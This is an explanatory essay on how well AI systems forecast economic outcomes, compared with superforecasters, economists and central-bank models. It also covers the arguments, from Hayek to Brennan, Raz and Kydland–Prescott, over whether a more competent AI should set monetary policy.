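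Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Fed's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, in which an AI system only matched market prices. The system's explanations show that it relied heavily on those prices. About a week before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while market prices implied a little over 90 and the AI system gave just under 90. This is weak evidence that humans forecast better, because a 92 percent forecast is within 0.0064 of a perfect Brier score when the event happens. The superforecasters' extra confidence therefore improved their score very little, and they would have received the worst possible score if the Fed had not cut. A longer record would be more persuasive. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed, but it chose the examples it gives.

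Some AI developers have beaten prediction markets. One of the people behind the company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. Such cases may not be typical, because developers whose bots lost money have less reason to talk to reporters.

### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs a cleaner test than ForecastBench because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the people's forecasts. From January to April 2026, ten "Pros", who are among the platform's best forecasters, competed against ten bots on 99 questions. Metaculus had picked the bots by their results on other questions.

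The score compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. If the Pros gave 60 percent to the correct answer on a yes-or-no question, the bots get about −20 for giving it 49 percent and about −1 for giving it a little over 59 percent.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
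| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The Pros still won in 2026, but by so little that it could have been chance. Even so, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. Bots did better in teams. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The team result is more relevant to a government or central bank, which can consult ten bots if it can consult one.

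The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting tournament open to everybody. In the edition decided on 5 September 2026, hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of crude oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres. A Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. No AI system had won before. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang of Texas, who told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

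With hundreds of entrants and so few questions, the winner of any Cup needs luck as well as skill. The bots read much of the same news and often use the same underlying models, so their three high places are not independent successes. The people who enter are not necessarily the best human forecasters. The Cup gives the most points to whoever's forecasts are closest to the outcome for longest, which probably favours programs that can check the news day and night. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares such successes to "exhibition results". The Cup result is more convincing alongside the contest with the Pros, which had tighter controls and also ended nearly level.

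Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but it leaves open how well they do on conditional, causal and long-range ones. Even equal accuracy would matter in practice, because a superforecaster team can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A finance ministry could ask FutureSearch hundreds of questions for the price of one human forecast.

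### Estimating the economy before the official figures

General tournaments include only some economic questions. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four AI agents on sixteen US indicators, including output, inflation, unemployment and home sales. Their test, LiveMacroEval, covers figures released between December 2025 and May 2026. Each agent could search the web and made a new estimate every hour, from the last week of the period being measured until the official release. Making such short-range estimates, called nowcasting, is easier than forecasting a year ahead. The study compared the agents' estimates with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists.

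The main score depends on share prices. When an official figure differs from the economists' consensus, shares usually move within minutes, and past data show by how much for each indicator. The researchers used that relationship to convert each agent's disagreement with the consensus into a predicted share-price move, and compared it with the actual one:

score = (C − A) / (C + A)

A is the agent's total squared error, and C is that of the consensus. By definition, the consensus implies no surprise and so no move. Suppose shares fall by 0.5 percent after a release. If the agent's estimate implied a fall of 0.3 percent, its squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the consensus, and it scores 0.72. If its estimate implied a rise of 0.3 percent, its squared error is 0.64 and it scores −0.44.

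GPT-5 scored 0.004, the same as the economists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 did somewhat worse. This score gives more weight to figures investors care about, but it is a noisy measure of accuracy because share prices also move for unrelated reasons. The agents could also update their forecasts until the last minute, while economists submit theirs during the final week.

An agent that copied the consensus would also score zero, so Zhao and colleagues checked for copying. The agents' last estimates typically differed from the consensus by about 0.4 of a normal surprise, and they got no closer to it as the release approached. GPT-5 therefore seems to have tied with the consensus by making its own estimates.

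The agents did well on production and housing, where fresh weekly data may have helped them, but worse than economists on spending and prices. The average does not show this weakness, which matters to central banks. Two inflation measures and retail sales account for 87 percent of the average agent's shortfall. In a separate test with simulated bets, the Cleveland Fed's inflation model and the economists' consensus both beat all four agents on consumer prices. On output, three of the four agents beat the Atlanta Fed's model, but none beat the New York Fed's.

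GPT-5's written explanations suggest that it can calculate correctly and still reason badly. Researchers recalculated 652 sums from the explanations and found that 93 percent were right. But in one published example, GPT-5 started from output of $24,066 billion and growth at an annual rate of 1.3 percent, and calculated $24,379 billion for the next quarter. It had added a whole year's growth in three months; the right answer is about $24,144 billion. It then cut the figure "modestly" to $24,050 billion because some of the news was weak, which changed its forecast from growth to a slight contraction.

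A better design may fix some of this. In July and August 2026 the researchers tested a team of three agents, in which one did the research, another checked it, and a third coordinated them. The team scored 0.020, while the same model working alone scored −0.080. The team's forecasts differed less from the consensus and were right about the direction in 54 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for the single agent. Two months of releases are too few to show that the gain will last. The four models in the main test all date from 2025, so that test may understate what newer models can do.

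### Forecasting the next year

Machine-learning models trained directly on economic statistics have a longer record. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) compared several of them with the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. His own model, LGB+, builds a forecast from many small corrections. At each step it tries a decision tree and a straight-line relationship with one variable, and keeps whichever does better on data it held back.

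The comparison covers two periods, one before the pandemic (2007–2019) and one after its first shock (from 2021 or 2022, depending on the variable, to early 2025). Errors are shown as a ratio to the error of a simple baseline that extrapolates from a series' last four quarters, so a ratio below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than the baseline.

The table shows how the machine-learning model that forecast best before the pandemic performed afterwards. Choosing the model by its earlier results avoids picking a winner in hindsight. The figures are Goulet Coulombe's, for forecasts four quarters ahead.

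| Forecast | Survey, before | Best model, before | Survey, after | Same model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.08 |
| Inflation | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Output growth | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Industrial production | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

On housing starts, two models tied for first before the pandemic, and both beat the survey afterwards. Overall, the economists lost on three of the five variables but won on unemployment and inflation, which Congress has made the Fed responsible for. The later period covers only 13 to 17 quarters, and the baseline did badly on unemployment and industrial production, so the rankings within each row are more meaningful than the size of the numbers.

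The economists forecast unemployment better than the models because the models predicted a recession that never came. After the Fed raised interest rates in 2022, several indicators that had usually fallen before recessions fell again, including the production of materials such as chemicals and paper. The models had learned this pattern, so they predicted a downturn. Goulet Coulombe finds that the survey was the only forecaster he compared that avoided this mistake. Many economists expected a recession in 2023, but the survey's median forecasts did not show one. Goulet Coulombe credits the panel's judgement and up-to-date information, which help most when the economy stops behaving as it did in the past.

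That judgement failed on inflation. The survey had been the most accurate forecaster of next-quarter inflation before the pandemic, but afterwards its error was 1.59 times the baseline's. Kernel ridge regression, which predicts from past periods that resemble the present, had an error only 0.94 times the baseline's after the pandemic. But there was little reason to choose it in 2020, because until then it had done worse than the baseline on next-quarter inflation. It also did badly on next-quarter unemployment after the pandemic, with an error 3.11 times the baseline's.

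## Does forecasting skill lead to good policy decisions?

A forecaster can do well just by watching economic indicators, but a central bank has to know what its own decision would change. Many indicators predict what will happen without causing it, so changing them would not change the outcome, just as holding up a barometer's needle would not stop the rain.

### Rate cuts that precede recessions

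Central banks often cut interest rates shortly before a recession because they can see the economy weakening, so the dates alone can make the cuts look like the cause. The table shows 100 periods of an invented economy in which cutting rates always lowers the risk of recession.

| Economy beforehand | Periods with a cut | Recessions that followed | Periods without a cut | Recessions that followed |
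|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 6 (40%) | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Healthy | 5 | 0 (0%) | 75 | 3 (4%) |
| All periods | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 6 (7.5%) |

A *conditional forecast* predicts what follows if a stated event or policy occurs. Here, the correct conditional forecast is a 30 percent chance of recession after a cut and 7.5 percent otherwise. An investor who hears about a cut and knows nothing else should use those figures. The committee that decides on the cut needs a *causal forecast*, which predicts the difference that the policy itself would make. To get one, it can take the risk in each row and weight it by how often the economy is weak (20 percent of the time) or healthy (80 percent):

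Always cut: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 0% = 8%

Never cut: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 4% = 15.2%

Cutting therefore roughly halves the risk of recession, although the bottom row of the table seems to show that cutting quadruples the risk. The calculation works because the table records the only factor that affects both the cut and the recession. Real economies have many such factors, and nobody has measured all of them.

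AI forecasters can give misleading answers for the same reason. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause a disaster costing more than $1 billion. Its forecast was 62 percent if the US Congress paused the training of the most advanced AI systems by the end of 2026, and 8 percent if it did not. The model gave a pause only a 1.5 percent chance, and its explanation was that Congress would probably act only after some great shock, which would also make large damages more likely. It did not predict that the pause itself would cause disasters. Both forecasts could be reasonable, but a legislator who compared them to judge the effect of a pause would be badly misled.

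One remedy is to ask for many conditional forecasts that hold other influences fixed, as in the rows of the table. Astral Codex Ten points out that ten yes-or-no influences produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but little work for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. This method also can't correct for an influence that nobody thought to list.

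FutureSearch tells its system to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to forecast the outcome of each option. The company says this works only if one specific person is deciding, supplies the background, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. A charity awarding a grant meets these conditions, but an interest-rate decision does not, because a committee makes it and can reverse it at the next meeting. FutureSearch sells the system, and its evidence that the method works is mainly its own reading of the system's explanations.

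### When people respond to the policy

A policy can also change the behaviour that a forecast relies on. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique. The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment:

u = u* − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

As before, u is unemployment, u* is its lowest sustainable level and π is inflation. The new term, πᵉ, is the inflation that people expect. Suppose u* is 5 percent and people have long expected inflation of 2 percent. In the historical data, unemployment is half a point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds 2 percent. A forecaster who has learned this pattern will predict that raising inflation to 5 percent would cut unemployment to 3.5 percent. It does at first, but then workers and firms come to expect 5 percent inflation and set wages and prices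 accordingly. Unemployment returns to 5 percent, and inflation remains higher than before. A forecaster who has been accurate for decades may therefore be wrong once a government acts on the forecast.

The Lucas critique matters most when a government does something new. People have seen dozens of quarter-point rate changes, so their past reactions are a fair guide to the next one. For larger changes, economists model how households and firms form expectations, but those models can also be wrong. The Bank of England, for example, wrongly believed that expectations were anchored. Language models are trained on text about the Lucas critique and can apply it if someone asks. FutureSearch tells its system that other people may adapt to the decision, but the system still has the difficult task of estimating how much they will adapt.

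Old patterns can also fail when policy has not changed. According to Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher*, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warn that the AI boom is affecting supply and demand at once. Building data centres raises demand now, while higher productivity could lower inflation later. Both may shift the sustainable unemployment rate, which nobody can observe directly. Gazeta.ru reports that Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of Russia's central bank, has argued that AI is of limited use during such changes because it learns from old data. Her economists learned from old data too, so her objection is a reason to prefer people only if they notice sooner than AI does that the data have become a poor guide.

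### How well AI answers "what if" questions

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Some seemed not to fully understand the condition. Experts who spoke to the blog in 2026 thought that AI was still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters, but expected it to improve gradually.

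Causal forecasts are harder to test because we can observe only one course of events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and run the copy to see what happens.

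Lee and colleagues told nine models about one of two changes, the extra gold or a switch to a republican government. Every model's forecasts were better on average with this information than without it, by 0.013 to 0.062 on the Brier scale. These gains are small, and a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5 casts doubt on them. Adding a meaningless condition to the questions barely affected its score, but adding the change of government worsened it from 0.169 to 0.360. The researchers take this as evidence that the model responded to the change itself and not merely to the word "if", but its response made its forecasts much worse than always answering 50 percent, which would have scored 0.25. They describe these tests as demonstrations. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, so the game leaves out much of what the Lucas critique is about.

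A newer study, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), tests causal forecasts in the real world. Vivalt gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked the models to predict the results. Nearly all the studies were experiments that randomly assigned people to groups, so a difference between the groups measures the effect of the treatment. For example, the models had to predict how much new pricing schemes would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. The models could not search the web, and the results became public only after the models' training cutoffs.

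GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. If pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about half a point. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges that should have contained 80 percent of the results contained 75 to 83 percent.

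This is the best evidence so far that AI can make useful causal forecasts, but no human experts answered the same questions. Vivalt acknowledges that well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict. These experiments are also unlike interest-rate decisions, because giving cash to 500 families leaves national wages and prices almost unchanged, whereas a central bank changes its interest rate to affect the whole economy.

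AI models are also weak at applying a finding to a new setting. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, asked 19 models about the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. The best models were right about 84 percent of the time, though some of the papers may have been in their training data. The researchers then showed the models a finding from one setting and asked about a comparable effect in another. Average accuracy was 75 percent, but copying the first answer would have scored 70. When the two answers differed, average accuracy fell to 44 percent, and the models would have done better without seeing the first finding. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still got 81 percent of these cases right. Three economists who tried a few of them averaged 47 percent, so people may find them hard too.

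Such reversals matter in practice. For example, the effect of budget cuts on a country's debt burden depends on the multiplier. The models were also right only 19 percent of the time when a study had found no significant effect. An adviser with this weakness would too often tell ministers that a policy will have an effect.

AI models' errors can also favour one side of an economic dispute. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), by members of the same team, tested 20 models on 878 findings where supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would expect different results and the evidence matched one side. Seventeen models were more accurate when the evidence favoured the interventionist view. Average accuracy was 70 percent in those cases and 60 percent when the evidence favoured the market view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the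 other way. The gap was 20 points on health care but only 1 point on trade. A finance ministry can reduce random errors by averaging several models' answers, but this doesn't remove a bias the models share.

Almost nothing is known about AI forecasts over decades, because researchers would have to wait decades to score them. In the strategy game, the models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, which is slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. The models also underestimated the risk of disaster. At the longest ranges, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended up below a level that the models had given only a 10 percent chance of falling below. A government that used such forecasts to plan a pension system or a debt limit would greatly underestimate its risk.

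### Routine decisions and unique ones

Jon Danielsson, director of the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, argues in *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker* (2023) that the value of AI depends on the kind of decision. He places decisions on a range. AI does best at one end, on tasks that, like chess, have clear aims, fixed rules and a known set of moves, because the same events recur and supply plenty of data. For a central bank, these tasks include running payment systems and checking whether banks follow detailed rules. Economic forecasting and ordinary interest-rate advice are in the middle, where Danielsson thinks AI may come to outperform people.

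Financial crises and sudden surges of inflation are at the other extreme. Information is scarce, experts contradict one another, and officials may not know what their options are. They may even have to decide what they are trying to achieve, such as whether a bank rescue should put protecting taxpayers or preventing a panic first. Danielsson thinks people have the advantage here because they can draw on history, politics and ethics, and do not need a written rule for every case. He gives the example of EURISKO, a program that won a naval wargame in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships. A human admiral knows without being told that this is unacceptable.

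Danielsson explains why success in routine tasks does not qualify a system to manage a crisis, but he overstates the human advantage, because people also have few crises to learn from. By his own account, a typical central banker may face one in a career. The Fed's officials in October 1931 knew plenty of history and still tightened credit during a banking panic.

Personal experience seems to help forecasters. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) finds that in 2021, before inflation surged, people who had experienced earlier high inflation forecast better than those used to the calm decades that followed. Statistical methods that drew on a longer history also did better. The evidence is observational, and older people differ from younger ones in other ways. If experience was the reason, a central bank loses that advantage as its older staff retire. A language model is trained on accounts of far more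 crises than any official has lived through, though most of those accounts were written by people who knew how the crises ended.

Danielsson's 2023 argument applies best to systems that learn only from repeated events. Recent language models can also reason about unfamiliar cases from general knowledge. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared them with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, in simulations at the European Central Bank. The Q-learning algorithms were prone to behaviour resembling an extreme bank run. The language models were less so, but they behaved in varied and unpredictable ways, which would be a serious defect in a system that had to calm a panic. Backtests on past crises can't settle whether language models would handle a new one well either, because their training data includes accounts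 of those crises.

The speed of crises further weakens the human advantage. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that private firms' use of AI will make crises faster and more severe. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* warns that stress that once took days or weeks to develop can now develop in minutes or hours. Officials may not have time to spend a weekend agreeing on a rescue.

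Danielsson's case is strongest on the aims of policy. Forecasting records cannot show how much public money officials should risk to save jobs, but human officials have no measured advantage over AI in deciding that.

### Can one decision-maker know enough?

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of what matters in an economy is local knowledge, such as which machine is idle this week or which customer will accept a later delivery. No central office has all of this knowledge, and some of it is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but cannot fully put it into words or numbers. This is a problem for both human and AI planners.

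Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers use less, even though most of them do not know what happened. A planner would have to find out about the shortage, compare all the uses of tin and tell each manufacturer how much to save.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he added that a computer could now solve the equations for supply and demand almost instantly, and he described the market as an old-fashioned calculating device. He thought computers would be especially useful for planning long-term investment, because current prices provide little information about conditions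 decades ahead.

Lange's reply deals with calculation, but Hayek's main concern was where the numbers would come from. AI with access to plentiful data addresses part of that concern. A central bank can now watch payments almost as they happen and have a language model read thousands of company reports, which makes some local knowledge available centrally. Some tacit knowledge may also show up in data, such as when a shopkeeper's orders reflect a hunch about next month's customers.

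Some knowledge does not exist until people compete. A firm may discover how cheaply it can make something only when a rival undercuts its price. People also have reasons to mislead a planner. If a government used AI to divide credit among firms according to their reported prospects, firms would exaggerate them, and the policy would make the data less reliable. This is another form of the Lucas critique. AI forecasters also often rely on market prices, so a system that replaced the market would lose one of its best sources of information.

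Hayek's argument is therefore a reason to leave many decisions to markets, but a weak reason to prefer human central planners to artificial ones, because twelve committee members cannot know what millions of firms know either. Most countries already let one official body set the short-term interest rate, and more data can help with that decision only if the body understands what the data mean. Danielsson warns that the signs of the next crisis may not be in the observed data.

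### Predicting the committee's vote

In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) imitated the Fed's rate-setting committee with several AI agents that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One agent estimated the chances of a rate change from market prices, and another drafted three policy options. Three more played typical committee members, who studied economic data, debated the options and voted. The researchers ran the system five times for each of the 16 scheduled meetings in 2023 and 2024. The best version predicted 15 of the 16 decisions correctly (93.75 percent). In the one it missed, it got the direction right but the size wrong by a quarter of a percentage point.

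This result is less impressive because a program that always predicted no change would have scored 56.25 percent, as the Fed left its rate unchanged at nine of the 16 meetings. The agents also saw the market's odds and the officials' own published rate projections. Six of the meetings took place before GPT-4o's official training cutoff, so its training data may have included their outcomes. Hou and colleagues argue that the agents reasoned from the data they received and did not recall the outcomes, but their argument does not rule out contamination from the training data.

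*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) describes a similar but longer test, which simulated 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025 and gave a weaker result. The system's F1 score was 0.48. F1 combines how often predictions of each outcome are right with how many of the actual cases the system finds, and a perfect score is 1. F1 scores and accuracy are not directly comparable, but 0.48 is far from reliable prediction. Without debate, the agents were strongly biased towards leaving the rate unchanged.

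Even perfect accuracy in predicting the committee's decisions would show only that the system could imitate them. A perfect imitator of the 1931 Fed would have raised rates during the banking panic, and an imitator of the 1970s Fed would have let inflation climb. Suppose the committee makes the wrong choice at three of 16 meetings. The test would rank a system that always makes the right choice below one that copies all three mistakes, because the first would match the committee only 13 times and score 81 percent, while the second would score 100 percent.

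Simulated committees may still help investors, or a Fed chair who wants to anticipate colleagues' objections. The debate among the agents also partly answers Danielsson's claim that AI cannot reach decisions as a group. But agents that run on the same model are likely to share its blind spots, so they may be less diverse than their roles suggest.

### Evidence of better decisions

The obvious test is to let an AI system make its own recommendation before each meeting and see later whether it would have been better. But the economy's response to a single decision is too small to see. Suppose a quarter-point rise lowers inflation by 0.1 points a year later. Even in the calm years before the pandemic, the Bank of England's forecasts for one year ahead were typically wrong by about 0.6 points. If the errors are independent, the number of decisions needed to distinguish the effect from chance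 is roughly:

(2 × 0.6 / 0.1)² = 144

At eight meetings a year, that is 18 years of decisions. Forecast errors at neighbouring meetings are related, so the test would take even longer. Only meetings where the system and the committee disagree would help to compare them, so the test could outlast anyone's career.

Researchers can make faster progress by scoring forecasts of what policies will cause, using policies whose effects they can estimate well. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this on a small scale in a different field, with five policy changes on the Chinese social network Weibo. For each change, a statistical model uses earlier data to estimate what would have happened without it. Language models and twelve people familiar with the platform then use the same materials to answer the same 40 questions about whether activity rose, fell or stayed about the same. A finance ministry could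 run such a test whenever it introduces a tax or subsidy in some regions before others. It would need many policies, because 40 questions about five events are not 40 independent tests. The estimates of what would have happened without each policy can also be wrong.

Simulated economies are the main alternative for decisions that affect a whole country at once. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) puts a language model in charge of policy in six of them. Each simulator is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a set of equations for how households, firms and governments interact over time and respond to shocks. At each turn, the language model chooses a policy within limits, then receives the outcome and a score based on the economic results, not on how plausible its explanation is.

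A system may learn the quirks of a simulator instead of good policy, so Dubey and colleagues also test whether skill learned in one simulator carries over to another. A convincing comparison would also give human officials the same simulated economies, with the same information and losses. It would include economies new to both the officials and the AI system, some of them in crisis. If the AI system did better across simulators built on rival theories, and its causal forecasts of real policies were also more accurate, that would be good evidence that it judges the effects of policy better.

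## Should the more competent party decide?

Suppose an AI system passed such tests and judged the effects of economic policy better than any central bank. *Instrumentalism* is the view that good results are what justify authority. An instrumentalist would see a strong case for letting the system decide, because people who could lose their jobs or savings have more at stake in whether a decision is good than in who makes it.

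### The people who bear the cost

The philosopher Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that people have a right to competent decisions. He says a defendant owes nothing to a jury that ignored the evidence, or that convicted him because of a conspiracy theory or his religion. This holds even if the verdict happens to be correct and the jurors decided all their other cases well, because they exposed him to a serious risk that he could not refuse. Brennan's *competence principle* extends this to any decision that a state imposes by force and that can badly damage people's lives. Monetary policy is one of his examples, since bad policy can help turn a recession into a depression.

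American workers and depositors were in much the same position in October 1931, when they could not vote on the Fed's rate rise or escape its effects.

In most countries, voters do not elect central bankers or the officials who decide whether a medicine is safe, and few people think they should. Anyone who accepts this agrees that knowledge is sometimes a better qualification than popular support, and needs a separate reason to insist that the expert be human.

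The philosopher David Estlund has a well-known reply to would-be expert rulers: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what someone should eat without having any right to make them eat it. Brennan answers that his principle only keeps incompetent people from holding power and does not give that power to experts.

That answer makes the principle less useful to supporters of AI than it first seems. A committee does not become incompetent when a better decision-maker appears, just as a good surgeon is still good when a better one joins the hospital. But Brennan also judges decisions by the care that goes into them. If a committee refuses to look at a cheap, well-tested forecast, it starts to resemble the jury that ignored the evidence. The principle therefore supports a duty to consult a better forecaster much more readily than it supports letting that forecaster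 decide.

### When expertise brings authority

Joseph Raz linked competence more directly to *legitimacy*, the moral standing to make decisions that bind others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his central claim, the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority is normally legitimate for people who would act better, by the reasons they already have, by following its directives than by working things out themselves. For example, people have reason to pay a fair share towards public services, but few could calculate that share. A tax authority that can helps them by telling them what to pay. Its demand then replaces their own estimate, because a taxpayer who treats it as one opinion among several loses the benefit.

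Authority of this kind covers only the people and subjects for which following it works better, so an AI system could have authority about next year's inflation and none about pensions. *Authority and Expertise* similarly argues that the only plausible case for rule by experts is that they make up for other people's unreliability. Raz also allows exceptions where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. For example, a man should choose his own friends even if government psychologists might choose better ones for him. Instrumentalists and their democratic critics disagree about whether a country's budget is another such exception.

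Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's thesis gives experts too much authority. A client might do best by following a financial adviser's instructions exactly, but the adviser still has no right to demand it. Peter (2019) notes in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* that Raz agreed that expertise is not enough without something else, such as a need for coordination. In Peter's example, drivers have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, but they may fail to agree on a side until an authority picks one, which then gives them a reason to obey.

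Monetary policy also needs coordination, because a country cannot have a different official interest rate for each citizen. Competence matters more here than in traffic, where either side of the road will do, because the wrong interest rate can put thousands of people out of work. Good results achieved by luck are not enough. Peter imagines a panicking flight attendant who shouts random instructions that happen to get everybody off the plane, and she denies that the attendant has legitimate authority. An AI system with a short run of good results might be no better qualified than the attendant.

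Peter adds that expertise often cannot settle policy questions, because they combine uncertain facts with disputed values. When it cannot, authority must rest on people's accountability to one another, for instance through a procedure they have agreed to follow. But she also thinks officials lose legitimacy if they disregard available expertise. On her view, a proven AI system could have some authority over the forecast in monetary policy, but not over how much weight to put on unemployment.

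### Rules instead of judgement

The idea of taking monetary policy away from officials is much older than modern AI. In the late 1940s Milton Friedman wanted the government to use its budget to adjust the money supply and keep output steady. His research with Anna Schwartz then led him to favour a rule for money growth, so that officials' decisions would not destabilise the economy (Lothian and Tavlas, 2016). In *The Role of Monetary Policy*, an address he gave in December 1967 and published in 1968, he urged central banks to announce a steady growth rate for some measure of money and avoid sharp swings.

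Friedman was happy for a computer to control the money supply. In one of his last interviews, quoted in Gregory Mankiw's *Mac or PC?* (2007), he suggested a program that would increase it by something like 3 to 5 percent a year. He conceded that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better, but thought this would be rare. A speaker in *Monetary Policy Structures* suggested that Fed officials had resisted a money rule out of self-interest, since nobody would rank the head of "a modest accounting agency" among the country's most important people. In a 1995 interview quoted in Reason's *Abolish the Fed*, Friedman said he saw no chance of replacing the Fed with a rule.

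John Taylor, in *Preface to Italian Translation of Monetary History of the United States*, recalls finding in 1979 that Friedman's rule would have clearly outperformed actual policy, though an ideal rule might do better still. But Friedman's rule works only if people keep spending money at a steady pace. Economists call that pace velocity, and the relationship is approximately:

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + output growth

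If money grows by 4 percent, output grows by 3 percent and velocity stays the same, inflation is 1 percent. If people become cautious and velocity instead falls by 5 percent, total spending falls by about 1 percent, and Friedman's computer would not respond. In the early 1980s money growth stopped being a reliable guide to spending and inflation, and central banks lost interest in rules for money growth.

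The Taylor rule of 1993 sets the interest rate instead of the money supply. With the Fed staff's inflation estimate of 3.8 percent from September 2026, and on the assumption that output equals its potential, the rule gives:

2 + 3.8 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 2) + 0.5 × 0 = 6.7 percent

The Fed raised its rate only to between 3.75 and 4 percent. With the lowest of the staff's inflation figures, 3.2 percent, the Taylor rule gives a rate of 5.8 percent. Either the Fed's rate was much too low or the rule leaves out something important, and we can't tell which from the formula. Someone has to choose the inflation figure, so even using a rule requires judgement. Taylor did not want central banks to follow his rule mechanically.

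The Cato Institute argues that a rule is also the best way to deal with AI's effect on the economy. Credible estimates of how much AI will raise productivity differ by about a factor of ten. At a Fed conference in November 2026, even the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the Fed's AI task force, ruled out only the extremes. Cato argues that officials who follow a rule don't need to guess, because a productivity boom would show up in the data and the rate would adjust. But the Taylor rule depends on the economy's potential output, which nobody can observe. If AI has raised potential output by 4 percent and the staff have not noticed, the rule gives a rate 2 percentage points too high.

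Friedman's computer and a modern AI system are nearly opposite remedies for the failings of officials. The computer would need almost no knowledge of the economy, and its main advantage would be its predictability. An AI system that reads the news and chooses an interest rate has as much discretion as a committee. In a deliberately speculative article, the research firm Macro Hive suggests that such a system would be the ultimate independent central bank, because politicians could not accuse it of trying to influence elections. Politicians could still make that accusation against the people who built or instructed it.

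### Promises that competent officials break

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a reason to bind even well-informed, unselfish officials by rules. A government's best plan may stop being its best choice once people have relied on it, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*.

The relationship between inflation and unemployment from the Lucas critique shows how it works. Suppose the lowest sustainable unemployment rate is 5 percent, but officials would like 3 percent. Their inflation target is 2 percent, and they care equally about both aims:

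u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

L = (π − 2)² + (u − 3)²

| What happens | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials promise 2 percent inflation and keep their promise | 2.0% | 5.0% | 4.0 |
| People believe the promise and officials break it | 2.8% | 4.6% | 3.2 |
| People expect officials to break their promise | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0 |

If people believe the promise, officials can reduce the loss from 4 to 3.2 by allowing surprise inflation. But people can work this out, so they come to expect 3 percent inflation, and officials then gain nothing from a further surprise. Unemployment returns to 5 percent, and the country is worse off than if officials had been unable to break their promise.

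An AI system with the same aims and the same freedom would also end up with a loss of 5, even if its forecasts were better. It would do better only if people could be confident that it would keep its promises, for example because its program was public and very hard to change. Anyone who could change the program would still face the original temptation.

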